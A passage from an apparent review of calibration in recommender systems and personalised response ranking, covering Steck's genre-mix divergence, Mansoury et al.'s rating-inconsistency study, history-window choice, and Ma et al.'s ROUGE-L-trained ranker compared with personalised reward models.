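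Such a test must also establish which changes lasted. Li and colleagues' human study could help, because participants in later surveys continued to rate the preferences linked to earlier events. A rating that changes after an event and stays at its new level is better evidence of a lasting change than one that is back at its old level two weeks later.

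## Recommender systems: inconsistent ratings and old histories

Recommender systems often have hundreds of a user's past choices to learn from, and researchers have studied both inconsistent users and outdated preferences. But they have usually used the field's own definition of calibration, in which a list's mix of categories should match the mix in the user's history. We can therefore learn little from their results about whether predicted probabilities are right.

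### Matching the mix

Harald Steck of Netflix introduced this meaning in 2018, in *Calibrated Recommendations*. Write p_c for the share of category c in the user's history and q_c for its share in the recommended list. The usual measure of miscalibration is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ p_c · ln(p_c / q̃_c), with q̃_c = (1 − α)q_c + αp_c

The small weight α, usually 0.01, mixes the history's category shares into the list's. Without it, a category that appears in the history but not in the list would make the divergence infinite.

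Suppose a user's history is 70% drama and 30% comedy, and the service recommends only dramas. The adjusted shares are 0.997 for drama and 0.003 for comedy, so the divergence is

0.7 · ln(0.7/0.997) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.003) = −0.25 + 1.38 = 1.13

A list of ten films with seven dramas scores 0, one with eight scores 0.03 and one with nine scores 0.15. Leaving out the last comedy therefore raises the score far more than leaving out the first two. This penalty depends heavily on α. With α at 0.001, the all-drama list would score 1.82.

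To improve the match, Steck re-ranks the output of an ordinary recommender. His method builds the list one film at a time, each time picking the film that maximises

(1 − λ) · (total predicted score) − λ · (divergence)

He tested it on MovieLens, a collection of real people's film ratings. For lists of ten, setting λ to 0.5 reduced the average divergence from 0.68 to 0.27. Recall, the share of a user's held-out films that made the list, fell only from 0.209 to 0.199. With λ at 0.99, the divergence was 0.05 but recall fell to 0.090.

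### Right probabilities, wrong mix

A model can have correct probabilities and still produce an unbalanced list. Suppose it correctly assigns a 70% probability to the user's next film being a drama and 30% to it being a comedy, and also assigns the correct probability to each film within its genre. Steck estimates from MovieLens data that the most probable film in a genre is about 2.1 times as probable as the tenth. Since 70% is 2.3 times 30%, the tenth drama is still more probable than the top comedy, so ranking films by probability puts ten dramas at the top.

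The divergence can also be zero when the model's probabilities are badly wrong. Suppose a model recommends seven dramas and three comedies and gives each film a 95% chance of pleasing the user, but the user likes only half of them. The divergence is still zero because it depends only on the genres.

The two kinds of calibration also differ in what they imply for a user's less frequent choices. If someone picks concise responses 70% of the time, 70% may be the right forecast whatever explains the other 30%. Matching the mix means giving this user long responses 30% of the time. That makes sense if the user has a real minority interest, or if two people share an account, a case Steck mentions. It makes much less sense if the long choices were mistakes or were made before the user's taste changed.

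Even when a user's preferences really are mixed, matching the mix without knowing which style suits which context lowers accuracy. Always giving concise responses suits this user 70% of the time, while picking the style at random in the same proportions suits them only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

### What "inconsistent" means for ratings

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2019), in *The Relationship Between the Consistency of Users' Ratings and Recommendation Calibration*, found that users with inconsistent ratings tend to get less calibrated lists. But they define inconsistency as disagreement with other people. They measure it as the distance between a user's rating of a film and the film's average rating, averaged over all the films the user has rated. Someone who gives five stars to a film that averages two has an inconsistency of three on that film.

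This measure can be high for a steady user and low for an erratic one. Suppose a harsh critic always gives one star less than the average. Their inconsistency is 1, although they never contradict themselves and rank films in the same order as other people. Another user, who tosses a coin to choose between three and four stars for films that average 3.5, has an inconsistency of only 0.5. Response instability like that in the kidney study can raise the measure, but so can unusual taste or a habit of giving low ratings. To separate these causes, researchers would have to ask people to rate the same films again.

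Mansoury and colleagues used about a million MovieLens ratings by 6,040 people, and a list of ten recommended films for each person. They grouped the people by how inconsistent they were, then correlated the groups' average inconsistency with their average divergence.

| Algorithm | How it recommends | Correlation across groups |
|---|---|---|
| UserKNN | Finds users with similar ratings | 0.93 |
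| ItemKNN | Finds films with similar ratings | 0.96 |
| SVD++ | Fits hidden factors to the ratings | 0.53 |
| ListRankMF | Fits hidden factors to rankings | 0.88 |

These correlations look very strong, but averaging within groups removes most of the variation between individuals. Suppose the correlation across individual users were only 0.1, so that inconsistency explained 1% of the variation in divergence. If we sorted the 6,040 users into ten equal groups, the correlation between the group averages would typically be about 0.92. (Mansoury and colleagues' groups cover equal ranges of inconsistency, so their sizes differ and the exact figure would too.)

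The results are therefore decent evidence of a trend across the population, but they don't show that we could use a person's inconsistency to predict how well a list will match their history. We would need the correlation across individuals to judge that, and Mansoury and colleagues don't report it. They also leave the number of ratings per user to future work, though it could affect the result because a short history gives a less reliable mix to match.

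### Which part of the history to match

The usual target is the mix in the user's whole history, which may include tastes the user no longer has. Suppose someone watched 70 dramas and then 30 comedies. A list of seven dramas and three comedies matches this history perfectly, even though the user's last 30 films were all comedies. The table shows how the same list scores against other targets.

| Part of the history used as the target | Drama | Comedy | Divergence of a list with 7 dramas and 3 comedies |
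|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 films | 70% | 30% | 0 |
| Last 50 films | 40% | 60% | 0.19 |
| All films, each weighted 5% less than the next | 21% | 79% | 0.50 |
| Last 30 films | 0% | 100% | 1.18 |

The list hasn't changed, so a good score is only as meaningful as the target. Steck's formula for the user's mix can allow for this by weighting each past film according to how recently the user watched it, although he used no such weights in his experiments.

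A short window of viewing history has the same weakness as a small set of comparisons. If a user consistently chooses comedies 30% of the time and dramas otherwise, there is a 17% chance that five films will all be dramas. If the calibration target is based on only those five films, a list of only dramas looks perfectly calibrated. Steck acknowledges that the genre mixes are estimated from limited data, but suggests ignoring this and comparing them directly.

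One of Steck's extensions mixes the user's history with a general prior, such as an even split between genres or the average mix of all users. If an even split between drama and comedy has a weight of 0.2, a history of five dramas gives a target of 90% drama and 10% comedy. Steck proposes this to introduce people to new genres, but it would also help to avoid reading too much into a short history. However, the prior's weight is constant, whereas the influence of a Bayesian prior would fade as the history grew.

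Researchers have only begun to study how long the window should be, and the best length probably differs between domains. A good test is which window's genre mix best predicts the mix of films the user watches next. Choosing the window whose mix the recommended lists match most closely would be a mistake, because the recommender may simply favour the genres that dominate that window.

In a 2025 survey of 53 papers, also called *Calibrated Recommendations*, da Silva and Jannach find that methods usually treat the user's mix as fixed. Among the few exceptions, one method gives recent choices more weight, and another uses a neural network to predict a user's future mix from past changes. Da Silva and Jannach conclude that even methods that account for time don't adapt to changes as they happen. They also consider it unclear how any of these methods should treat a new user with little or no history.

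The evaluations make it hard to tell which approach works for people whose tastes change. According to da Silva and Jannach, 88% of the papers test only on existing data, and about a quarter don't report how they divided it into training and test sets. Some of the others divide it at random, which is a poor test of adaptation because the training set then includes choices the user made after the ones the system is supposed to predict.

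Only one of the papers tested a method on a live service. The method matched the popularity of recommended items to that of each user's past choices, and it promoted less popular items without reducing the click rate. This is encouraging, but the method targeted item popularity rather than changes in taste.

The survey also warns that averages can hide users for whom calibration makes recommendations worse. Pooled calibration figures for preference models have a similar weakness.

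### Ranking responses without labelled comparisons

A user's history may also contain text that the user wrote, so a system may not need comparisons. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, describe a small ranking model that works without them. A language model generates 64 candidate responses from a request and a profile of the user. The ranker scores each response using the language model's internal vectors for the request, the profile and that response, then picks the one with the highest score.

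The ranker learns from text that real users wrote earlier or, for some tasks, from reference answers written for them. Its training target is ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order. "No labelled comparisons" therefore means that nobody has to choose between responses, but training still requires a reference text for every example.

Ma and colleagues compare the ranker with personalised reward models on three datasets built from Amazon, Yelp and Google reviews. The task is to explain why a product or place suits a particular user. Four of the reward models (VPL, PAL, PReF and LoRe) appear in earlier sections. A fifth, GPO (group preference optimisation), takes a user's labelled examples as input when it makes a prediction. The table shows the average ROUGE-L of the selected responses.

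| Method | Uses comparisons from the user | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranker | No | 0.264 | 0.191 | 0.169 |
| VPL | Yes | 0.263 | 0.192 | 0.170 |
| PAL | Yes | 0.260 | 0.190 | 0.161 |
| PReF | Yes | 0.260 | 0.179 | 0.153 |
| LoRe | Yes | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0.154 |
| GPO | Yes | 0.269 | 0.196 | 0.174 |

VPL is ahead on two datasets and the ranker on one, in each case by at most 0.0013. Ma and colleagues describe this as a match within noise. They are probably right, but they trained the ranker only once in each setting, so they have no direct measure of the noise.

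Users made none of the comparisons in this experiment, so it doesn't show that a few comparisons add nothing to what a system can learn from a user's past text. Ma and colleagues built the comparisons from up to eight of each user's earlier interactions, taking pairs of generated responses and labelling the one with the higher ROUGE-L as "chosen". These labels show which response shared more words with one particular text. A person's own choice could reveal a preference that the text doesn't.

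Word overlap is also a crude substitute for preference. If the reference is "the service was quick and the food was fresh", the response "the service was slow and the food was stale" has a ROUGE-L of 0.78, while "fast staff, fresh ingredients" has only 0.15. On these three datasets, ROUGE-L and BLEU, which counts shared short phrases, gave the same candidate the highest score for only 17% to 28% of requests. People may also like to read something different from what they write. For example, someone who writes two-line reviews may want detailed advice.

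In a check similar to the swap test for VPL, Ma and colleagues gave each user another user's fitted parameters or examples, and the average ROUGE-L changed by at most 0.0008 for every trained method. The ranker's score on Amazon is about 0.07 above that of a nearly random selection, so at most a little over 1% of this gain comes from information about the individual user. The rest presumably comes from learning what the reference texts on each site look like in general. GPO's lead of about 0.005 can't come from the individual user's examples either.

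Neither past text nor comparisons made much difference at this stage, so the ranker's good score is not evidence that past text can replace comparisons. Ma and colleagues suggest that the language model had already personalised the candidates, since it saw the user's profile before writing them. That is plausible, but another explanation is that the artificial comparisons contained hardly any information about individual taste. Repeating the experiment with users' own choices would help distinguish these explanations.

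Users had longer histories in six other datasets, mostly of news headlines, paper titles, tweets and answers to questions, but more history didn't always help. For headlines, the score was 0.195 for users with 50 to 99 earlier examples but 0.139 for those with 100 or more. Old examples could be partly responsible, but people who write that many headlines may differ in other ways. The system also puts only the three most relevant examples in the prompt, and Ma and colleagues don't break down the results by the age of those examples.

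Ma and colleagues call their ranker calibrated, meaning that it is good at picking out responses close to the user's text. Its score predicts how much a response overlaps with that text relative to the other candidates, so it isn't a probability that the user will prefer one response to another. Turning score differences into such probabilities would require data on real choices. A few choices from the user could then show whether that person departs from the general pattern.
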